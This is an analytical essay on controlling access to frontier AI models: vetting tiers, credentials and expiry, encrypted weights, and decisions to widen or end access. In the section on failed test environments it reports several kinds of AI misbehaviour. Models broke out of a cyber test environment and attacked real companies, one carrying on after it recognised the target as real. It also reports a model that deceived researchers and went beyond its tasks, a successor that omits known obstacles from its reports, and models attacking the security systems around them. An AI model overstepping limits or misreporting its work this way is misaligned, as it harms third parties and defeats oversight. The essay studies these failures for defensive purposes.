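By November 2026, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program for advanced functions on Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models. Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days by default to look for misuse, as it does for cyber users. It does not give the number of participants or an end date for their access. The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the subjects they cover. On a general benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored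 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

### Giving customers the results without the model

Customers who cannot join a tier may still be able to buy the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore runs Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. The customer chooses which code to scan, and the product returns a list of flaws with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each.

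Other security companies are building Mythos 5 into their own products on the same principle. OpenAI has a similar scheme in which approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of their clients. Anthropic requires an approved firm to get separate permission for each service it offers and to have its staff review everything the client receives. The client may not prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

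This arrangement reaches far more defenders than vetting can, and it removes most ways of misusing the model, but not all, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source software into a folder and submit it. The arrangement's protection depends on how well Anthropic checks what people scan.

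### Who decides which defenders get access

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree on principle. Anthropic picked a small group of defenders, and OpenAI objected to making such decisions centrally.

Anthropic's approach makes sense if vetting is slow and the head start is short. Repairing code that 100 million people depend on protects more people than repairing a small firm's website, and 200 organisations are easier to watch than thousands of strangers. The hypothetical vetted tier in the earlier misuse example had 500 accounts, one malicious user and five harmful successes a week. A tier of 5,000 accounts with the same malicious share would produce 50 a week. To keep the number at five, vetting would have to cut the malicious share from one in 500 to one in 5,000, which identity checks alone are unlikely to do. They deter people who fear prosecution, but a criminal with a clean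 record and a real passport would pass.

OpenAI objects that a list drawn up by one company will leave out people who need help. Anthropic largely concedes this, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI rejected choosing members by name, but it still makes central decisions. It sets the checks, decides which uses count as authorised and can turn applicants away. In October, Anthropic began taking applications under published criteria, and after that the two companies differed mostly in who may reach the higher tiers and how many users each customer may have.

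Choosing users by name led organisations to spend two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Published criteria are fairer, since a rejected applicant can see what evidence was missing and apply again after seven days. However, Anthropic's terms don't let applicants appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government also has a say in the top tier, but a power grid operator in another country may not want its security testing to depend on Washington.

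Axios points out that selective access also lets both companies earn money from their most dangerous models while they consider listing on the stock market. This gives each company a reason to favour customers who will spend heavily, though it does not make the restrictions insincere. Anthropic did offer up to $100 million in free use to Glasswing members and others during the preview.

Large firms gain the most from these programmes. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, and they had the model two months before the June expansion. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user of GPT-5.6-Cyber, told OpenAI that in less than a day the model completed tasks that its predecessors had failed at over several weeks of trying on and off. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its own announcement, but if it is even roughly right, a rival without access would struggle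 to compete on price or speed.

Small defenders face several obstacles. To enter Anthropic's Red Team tier, an in-house team needs evidence such as a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without a public credential can qualify with two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, but only if it has been registered for a year. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot enter the tier and must settle for Defense Access or apply to OpenAI. A clinic with no security staff has little use for any tier and will depend on a vendor that has access.

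Admission to a tier also does not prove that a customer meets all its conditions. To join the Red Team tier, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, uses devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic could remove a customer for a false statement, but only an inspection would show whether the statement was true. Anthropic enforces a few conditions in software. On its developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its sign-in settings meet the tier's rules, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit in either of the two higher tiers, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no user limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those whose work has nothing to do with security.

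## Enforcing restrictions and expiry

Enforcing an access grant requires software that refuses requests outside its terms and people who notice when that software fails. For example, a hypothetical grant to a testing firm lets four named employees use one unreleased checkpoint and its helpful-only version from 2 to 16 March, with at most 10,000 requests a day and no further training of the model.

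### One grant from issue to end

Before 2 March, the developer confirms the four people's identities and that they work for the firm. Hurel and colleagues also recommend assessing the evaluator's security before granting access. Some evaluators already do much of this work. In February, METR (2026) said it checks backgrounds and references when hiring and lets staff sign in only with FIDO2, a standard that replaces passwords with a cryptographic key stored on a device. Most of its services accept logins only from devices it has approved.

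The developer then issues each employee a credential, a digital key that their software sends with every request. If the four employees shared one, the developer could not tell from its records who had done what, and revoking it would lock out all of them. Following the principle of least privilege, each credential covers only the two versions of the model and the functions in the grant. Someone who stole one could still do harm by questioning the helpful-only version, but could not retrain it or reach any other unreleased model.

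When a request arrives, the server checks that the credential is genuine and still in force, that it covers the requested model version and function, and that the account has not used up its daily allowance. If an employee tries to start a fine-tuning job on 5 March, the server refuses because the grant does not include that function. It also refuses the 10,001st request of the day.

The server has to make these checks on every request, because long tasks can outlast a login. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. If the server checked only at sign-in, an agent that started such a run at 11 p.m. on 16 March would still be working at 2 p.m. the next day. METR does the same on its own network, where a server between its staff and the models checks authorisation for each request. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its outputs.

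The server also records who connected, when, and which functions they used. Charnock and colleagues recommend such audit trails, but the records help only if someone reviews them. METR feeds the logs from most of its systems into software that searches for signs of a hijacked account. Alerts still unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior or to a wider group. A developer that follows the EU Code may have less to review, since it needs an evaluator's permission to store or analyse the content of tests. The developer can still count requests and see where they come from, which is enough to spot an account that suddenly triples its use.

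The credentials stop working at the end of 16 March, in a time zone that both sides have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of auditors in other industries, who receive temporary accounts that disable themselves. The developer then uses a checklist to remove the evaluators' remaining access, such as to shared folders and chat channels. It should already have closed the account of anyone who left the firm during the fortnight and asked about any unused accounts. METR removes most access through a routine process when someone's role changes, and periodically reviews who has access to catch anything that process missed.

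The firm still holds its transcripts, which may include working attack code. Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for how evaluators store and retain such material, and a contractual duty to destroy it. The developer usually can't verify the deletion and has to accept the firm's word. Evaluators may also need to keep transcripts for a while to defend a finding, so a contract can set a separate deletion date for the data, some months after the report.

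Old data remains a risk until it is deleted. In May 2026, METR learned from an outside researcher that a fault in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished results (METR, 2026). The viewer's database was supposed to hold only outputs from public models, but some from sensitive models had been added by mistake. Attackers were probing METR's systems during the same period, perhaps seeking access to frontier models, but METR believes they did not find the fault or read any non-public data.

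### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual. They assign sole responsibility to the developer for all technical controls and for procedural controls against capability reconstruction. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the other procedural controls and all contractual ones. The table below summarizes their list.

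| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves for access to weights; environments that block exports | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | API limited to the agreed task; information kept in separate compartments | Approval on a need-to-know basis; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting data for distillation |
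| Safety bypass | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited access for attack testing; coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Duty to report dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours; legal protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving; secure handling environments | Security training; protocols for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents |
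| Credential compromise | Multifactor sign-in; hardware keys; least privilege | Monitoring for unusual use | Duty to report breaches; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular checks of who has access; termination checklists | Expiry clauses; identification of dormant accounts |

The list has no row for model manipulation, although the same report rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning, which the report lists under safety bypass, partly fills the gap.

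Organizations that receive access should also be responsible for some technical controls, as a theft from METR shows. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key that a METR researcher had placed on a personal cloud server. A fault in an app had left the server open to the internet for several days. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

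METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. Its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens, so heavy use and rate-limit errors did not look unusual. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests the developer had rejected. Because METR was not paying, it received no bill, and no spending limit was available for keys of that kind.

The developer would have had to provide a spending limit, but METR could have kept the key off an outside server itself. After the theft, METR tightened its rules on where staff may put credentials, added spending alerts where it could, and made its credentials expire sooner. A key that expired after seven days would have limited the thieves to a week of use, or about $200,000 of credits at an even rate, provided they could not take the replacement key from the same server.

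A developer can manage more of the technical controls itself by supplying the evaluator's computers. Anthropic has begun to do this with METR, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can manage these machines as it does its staff's, but least privilege is harder to apply to people whose job is to look into everything. The arrangement also settles much of the earlier dispute over publication. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited matters such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

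### Why an expiry clause is not enough

Suppose the testing firm's contract ends on 16 March, but the developer issued credentials with no end date. Unless somebody closes the accounts, the server will keep answering requests after that date. If an employee keeps using the model, the developer can sue the firm for breach of contract, but someone who stole a credential never signed the contract and can keep using the model until somebody notices.

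Without automatic expiry, the developer depends on staff remembering to close each account. If 300 outside accounts are due to close each year and staff close 98% of them on time, six stay open. After three years without a review there would be 18, and an attacker would need only one of them. Automatic expiry closes forgotten accounts, so an account stays open only if someone decides to extend it. However, an evaluation that overruns may lose access in the middle of a test, so the developer and the evaluator need a quick way to agree on an extension.

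Automatic expiry alone does not let a developer revoke access early. Some credentials contain a digitally signed end date, which the server can check without looking anything up. But unless the server also consults a list of cancelled credentials, it will accept one that the developer wants to cancel. A common solution is to make each credential expire well before the grant does, for example after an hour when the grant lasts 15 days. The evaluator's software requests a new credential every hour, and the server issues one only if the grant is still in force, so access ends within an hour of the developer withdrawing the grant. The seven-day keys in Anthropic's Defense Access tier work on a similar principle, though a stolen key could remain useful for up to a week.

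Expiry also has to cover every route to the model. An evaluator who runs programs on the developer's servers may leave behind a scheduled task or a second account with no end date. Hurel and colleagues describe access to computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Creating a separate environment for each grant and deleting all of it on the last day is safer than closing one login, which may not be the only one.

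### People the grant did not name

Time limits offer no protection when unauthorised people have access from the first day, as reportedly happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, according to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes.

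Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg's report, said that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, but did not confirm the details. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that there was activity outside that environment. All these accounts rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

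If the reports are right, Anthropic had vetted about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing, but people outside those organisations used the model through a supplier. A developer's list of users therefore has to name the staff of its contractors too, and their credentials have to be as narrow as an evaluator's. The developer could also compare the accounts that used the model each day with the list of approved people. This would probably expose an outsider with their own account, but not one using an approved person's account.

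### Weights that leave the developer's servers

All of these controls work because the developer runs the server. Meta gave up that advantage in February 2023, when it sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Once the weights appeared on BitTorrent, anyone could copy them, and Meta's list of approved researchers no longer limited access in practice. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak.

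A technical licence would let a developer send out weights that stop working on a set date. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file. The developer keeps the decryption key.
2. The customer loads the file onto a machine with a secure enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
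3. The developer's licence server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. An altered program, such as one without the date check, would have a different fingerprint.
4. If everything matches, the licence server issues a signed licence that names the machine, the permitted functions and the end date. It also sends the decryption key, locked so that only that enclave can open it.
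5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers requests. It checks the date as it works, and on the end date it erases the key and the decrypted weights.
6. To continue, the customer's machine sends a new attestation. If the developer refuses to renew, it does not release the key again, and the customer has a large file that nobody there can read.

The date check needs a clock that the customer cannot set back. The enclave could fetch the time from the developer's server or count its own work, as Petrie's chip licences do with clock cycles. Alternatively, the developer could release the key for short periods. If each release lasts 24 hours, a refusal to renew takes effect within a day, but the model also stops if the customer's connection fails for longer than that. A site with no internet connection might need 30-day releases, and a refusal could then take a month to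 take effect.

Most of the necessary technology exists. Manufacturers sell processors with secure enclaves, and encrypting files and signing licences are routine. But Charnock and colleagues warn that enclaves may be too inefficient for large computations, and it is uncertain how long the protection would last when the customer owns the machine and can examine it for years. According to Hurel and colleagues, one way to steal a model from the hardware that runs it is to infer secrets from the computer's physical behaviour.

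Decrypted weights cannot expire once they are outside the enclave. Weights are only numbers, and the date check is in the separate program that reads them, so anyone with a copy can run it using a program that does not check the date. Training the model to stop answering after a certain day would not help much either, because whoever runs the copy supplies the date and can retrain the model.

A licensing scheme therefore has to prevent the first leak, which gets harder with every customer. Suppose 50 customers hold licensed copies and each has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking the decrypted weights. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%, in one year and about 63% over two years. Expiry reduces the number of copies at risk in later years, but it has no effect on a copy that has already leaked.

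Offline licensing of AI chips would control the hardware rather than the model. A chip with an expired licence would stop running any model, including harmless ones. The same weights would still run on chips without such a lock, including those already sold. Chip licences therefore suit a government that wants to limit how much computing someone can do, while a developer that wants to end one customer's use of one model needs to control the decryption key.

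| Arrangement | What stops on the end date | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | All use through the account | Keep earlier outputs |
| Encrypted weights in an enclave | The model on that machine | Keep earlier outputs and an unreadable file |
| Licensed AI chip | All AI work on that chip | Run the same model on an unlicensed chip |
| Decrypted weights | The legal right to use them | Run, copy and retrain the model indefinitely |

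### When the test environment fails

In July 2026 several developers found that an evaluation could do serious harm even when everyone involved had permission to use the model. Irregular, the security firm that also tested GLM-5.3, supplied environments in which developers' models attacked simulated companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from one of these environments and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, although the prompt stated that they had none.

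The most serious case involved Opus 4.7, which in four runs obtained credentials and database access from a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. The database held several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. It also obtained credentials from a security company and used them to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised another company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The models had their usual safety training but ran without safety classifiers, which Anthropic says would have blocked these actions.

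Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started reading transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April, by 24 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

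The relevant records had therefore gone unread for up to three months. The harmful runs were also rare, at six of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews only after the tests were over, and only on a sample of transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Even if it had included one, the review would have come too late to protect the companies.

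Other developers had the same problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes Irregular describing the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular declined to say whether the issue had affected other clients. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had also affected Google. Irregular says it told all four companies in late July, but they disclosed their incidents separately, with Google last. The notification clauses that Hurel and colleagues recommend would oblige an evaluator to tell the developer it is working for, but would not necessarily oblige anyone to tell the public or other developers whose models run in the same environment.

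Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By 31 August it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The second account is more convincing because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic made both assessments itself, and it planned an independent review with METR.

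External cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models stayed suspended for what Reuters, quoting the company, called "several weeks". Anthropic announced on 31 August that they had resumed, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

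- Tests run by default in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the main runs, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
- Evaluators confirm that each task is solvable. In two of the three incidents, the model had gone looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target.
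- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are in scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

An access grant should therefore state where the evaluator will run the model, as well as who may use it, which functions they may use, for what purpose and until when. The testing firm's grant could require an isolated environment that both sides inspect before the first run, a monitor that can stop a run, and a report to the developer within 24 hours if anything gets out of the environment. Hurel and colleagues come close to this with their joint security standards for evaluations. However, they published in May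 and focused mostly on harm people cause through attacks or mistakes, rather than misbehaviour by the model itself.

These conditions make evaluations slower and sometimes less realistic. Human attackers use the internet, so AISI had deliberately connected its test systems to it when Mythos 5 acted against real developers. Anthropic still allows for such tests on unreleased models, but it first wants to establish with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Preparation also takes time from the access window. Anthropic wants the model under test to probe the environment, ideally at length, and the evaluator cannot start this until it has the model. In the invented five-day plan, set-up takes two days and the report takes one, so one extra day of checks would halve the two days left for the main runs.

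## Deciding when to widen, renew or end access

Automatic expiry closes an account on the agreed date, but the developer still has to decide whether to grant access again. It faces a similar decision when it widens access from a few testers to vetted defenders, or from those defenders to the public. In both cases, the default outcome if nobody makes a decision matters a lot.

### Access that ends and access that continues

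A developer can let access end unless someone renews it, or let it continue unless someone objects. Suppose a programme admits 500 organisations, and each year 4% of those that qualify stop qualifying because they drop their security work or a new owner takes over. If access continues by default, about 20 unqualified organisations still have it after one year and 39 after two, minus any that someone reports. If access instead expires after a year and the renewal check catches nine in ten of the unqualified organisations, about two remain after the first renewal.

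Ending access by default has drawbacks too. If 2% of the 480 organisations that still qualify forget to apply, the developer cuts off about ten legitimate defenders, possibly during an attack. Reminders and a short grace period would prevent most of these lapses. Renewal checks also take staff time, about 1,000 hours a year if each takes two hours.

Whether access should end or continue by default depends on the function. If one user who should not have access could do serious damage, as with a helpful-only model or help with writing exploits, access should end unless someone renews it. For ordinary use with all safeguards on, cutting off honest customers by mistake probably does more harm than leaving a few doubtful accounts open. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced for their cyber tiers include no renewal date, so as far as outsiders can tell, access to even the most permissive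 tiers continues until the company ends it.

Whole stages of a release also have defaults. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards needed to do this. The model therefore stays unreleased unless someone approves it. A public timetable reverses this default, because once a developer has promised access within days, someone inside the company has to object to stop the release.

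### Evidence that can justify widening

Capability results show how much harm a wider group of users could do. A low score can justify looser limits if the evaluators had enough time and enough access to the model's features to find out what it can do. If the score is high, looser limits require strong safeguards unless attackers can already download a comparable model.

Safeguard tests matter most when the next stage will admit strangers, because refusals and filters are then the main protection. The developer should test the configuration that the new users will receive and let testers try repeatedly to break the safeguards, as real attackers would.

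If a restriction is meant to give defenders a head start, the developer should consider how many fixes users have installed, rather than how many have been written. Press accounts of GPT-6 Cyber, the model OpenAI announced for security teams on 5 November 2026, show how easily the two are confused. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, CyberScoop reported that the model had developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that the owners had patched them all. TechCrunch described the same project as scanning for and preparing patches for 948 potential issues. If TechCrunch's version is right, many Linux users may still have been exposed.

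Misuse during the current stage is a clear reason to delay widening access. It can later support widening if the developer works out how the misuse happened, fixes the weakness and shows that the same method no longer works.

### What a trial without incidents shows

A period without incidents is only limited evidence that a developer can safely widen access. Suppose 300 independent users have had a model for three months without an incident. If a share *p* of such users would cause an incident in that time, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 0.0099. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The next table shows how poorly the trial distinguishes between rates, and what each rate would mean among a million users.

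| True rate | Chance that 300 users cause no incident | Users causing incidents among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |

Even the 1% limit holds only if the developer notices every incident and the users are independent. If the developer notices half of the incidents, the limit doubles to about 2%. If the 300 people work at six firms, and a break-in at one firm would expose everyone there, the developer has observed only six separate cases and the limit rises to 39%.

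The last column is also calculated as if the public resembled the 300 users, which it doesn't. The developer admitted those users because they seemed trustworthy, and a public release includes the people it would have turned away. A trial of 30,000 trusted users would lower the limit to about one in 10,000 but would still provide little evidence about the public.

A better trial would give the next stage's features to a random sample of the people who will eventually receive them. If 10,000 such accounts caused no incidents, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about three in 10,000 users would cause one, or 300 in a million. Attackers could still wait for the full release, so the developer would need to keep monitoring after it.

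### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

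OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious Chrome flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

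OpenAI then widened access to the model while limiting its cyber functions. A small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cyber work first, followed by users in Daybreak Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends for most defenders. Everyone else would get a model that refused requests for such work.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra Critical and announces the limits |
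| 3 September | Some organisations in Daybreak receive Astra; OpenAI promises it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days |
| 29 September | OpenAI adds "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card |
| By 27 October | Paying users and API developers receive GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that is also rated Critical |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with stricter limits on cyber requests |

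Astra's first stage was too short to produce much evidence. OpenAI had also started GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners, at the US government's request, but planned to wait weeks before widening access, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that wider access to Astra depended on any specific result from the first organisations. A few days with vetted customers might reveal a broken filter, but would not show how often the public would misuse the model or whether defenders had installed their patches. OpenAI therefore based its decision to widen access mainly on tests it had run before the rollout.

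In one of those tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and OpenAI runs filters outside the model. Astra also did better than earlier models on a harder OpenAI test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

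OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. However, Astra later attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulation run by AISI. OpenAI ran its test without cyber safeguards, so the test does not measure how often a customer would see such behaviour.

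OpenAI started with stricter safeguards than it meant to keep, and warned that they would "create more friction than we ultimately intend". It was right to start strict, because customers object less when a developer relaxes a limit than when it adds one. The safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. If a monitor paused a task in ChatGPT, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so it can narrow one user's access without closing the account.

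Price also affects access. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI kept Astra's protections on the new model, but an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about ten times as many attempts of the same length. A developer that tests its safeguards against a certain number of attempts should therefore retest them when it cuts the price.

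In November OpenAI narrowed access. In an internal test on recent Chrome flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early tests also showed that the new models were easier to jailbreak. OpenAI made them refuse more and conceded that they were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, only the smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red gets reduced cyber refusals at launch. More capability and weaker safeguards are both good reasons to narrow access, and OpenAI acted on them before release.

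### Why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's milder explanation that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

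A developer needs far less evidence to stop a release than to approve one. A few test runs in which a model deceives its testers are enough to show that it can, while hundreds of clean runs do not rule out deception. OpenAI could also stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra with little disruption, because no customer relied on it yet and the previous version stayed on sale.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Seven weeks after the cancellation, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Between the cancellation and that launch, it paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

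The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, still has a version of one of the faults. It matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this problem "blocker deception", and Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how much the new model improves on the cancelled one. A pass mark published in advance, such as leaving out a known obstacle in at most 2% of reports, would let outsiders check whether a replacement meets the standard that its predecessor failed.

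### Commercial pressure and customers who depend on a function

Developers face pressure to widen access almost immediately. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered rollout of GPT-6.2 Astra frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. The model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

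This timing does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same competitive market. But "sufficiently minimised" is a judgement, and the company making it loses sales while it waits. Developers can guard against this pressure by writing down, before a stage begins, which results would lead them to widen access and which would lead them to end it. An outside evaluator who can publish without the developer's approval could then report whether the developer followed these criteria.

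Withdrawing a function is harder than withholding it from the start, because customers have built their work around it. OpenAI has told reporters that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. A hospital that scans its systems with a free model may lack the staff to do this any other way. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Withdrawing more functions from defenders would not affect those attackers.

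In November OpenAI applied the stricter limits to a new model, which disrupts customers less than removing functions from one they already use. They can keep their existing tools while the older model remains available. But the older model also keeps its existing permissions, so this approach suits a gradual rise in risk better than an emergency.

A developer can make withdrawal easier by planning for it in the original grant. If each sensitive function has its own end date, the developer can let access to one lapse without closing the account. The developer can also use the grant to promise notice of ordinary changes, list the emergencies that allow immediate suspension, and name an older or more restricted model that users will move to.

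### A worked scheme

The scheme below is an illustration, not any developer's actual terms. It revises the two invented grants, one to a testing firm and one to a hospital's security team. Both end unless someone renews them.

| | Evaluator grant: the testing firm | Defender grant: the hospital's security team |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | An unreleased model and its helpful-only version; classifiers on or off; full chain of thought; log-probabilities; no fine-tuning | The released model, with its cyber classifier relaxed for finding and confirming flaws in the hospital's own systems; other safeguards unchanged |
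| Term | 20 business days, at least 12 of them with the final version | Six months |
| Checks | Before: identities, employment and the firm's security; both sides inspect the isolated test environment. During: request counts, and a monitor that can stop a run | Before: identities, employment and proof that the hospital runs the systems. During: automated misuse checks; the hospital confirms its list of users each month |
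| Renewal test | Up to ten more business days if the final version changed, access failed or a serious finding needs confirming | The hospital still runs the systems, used the function only on them, and has fixed the severe flaws it found or explained the delay; current safeguard tests still pass |
| Grounds for revocation | A stolen login, work outside the test plan, or a run that leaves the environment; never an unwelcome finding | An attack on anyone else's system, shared logins or a false statement; immediate suspension if a new jailbreak defeats the remaining safeguards |
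| Last day | All credentials stop working and the developer deletes the environment; the firm keeps its transcripts until six months after its report, then confirms deletion | The relaxed classifier returns to its normal setting after two weeks' notice; the hospital keeps the ordinary model and its scan results |

Suppose that after five months the hospital has found 40 flaws and repaired 34, including all nine severe ones, and two of its six named users have left. The developer renews access for the remaining four. If the hospital instead never replies to the reminders, it loses the relaxed classifier on the last day but can still use the ordinary model while it reapplies.

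Extending the same function to every hospital in the country would require different evidence, because this team's clean record doesn't show whether the developer's vetting would keep out impostors. The developer could hire testers to apply as fake hospital staff. If 3 of 60 fake applications succeeded, the vetting would be admitting about one impostor in 20, and the developer could decide whether to tighten it before extending access.

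## Government licences and review periods

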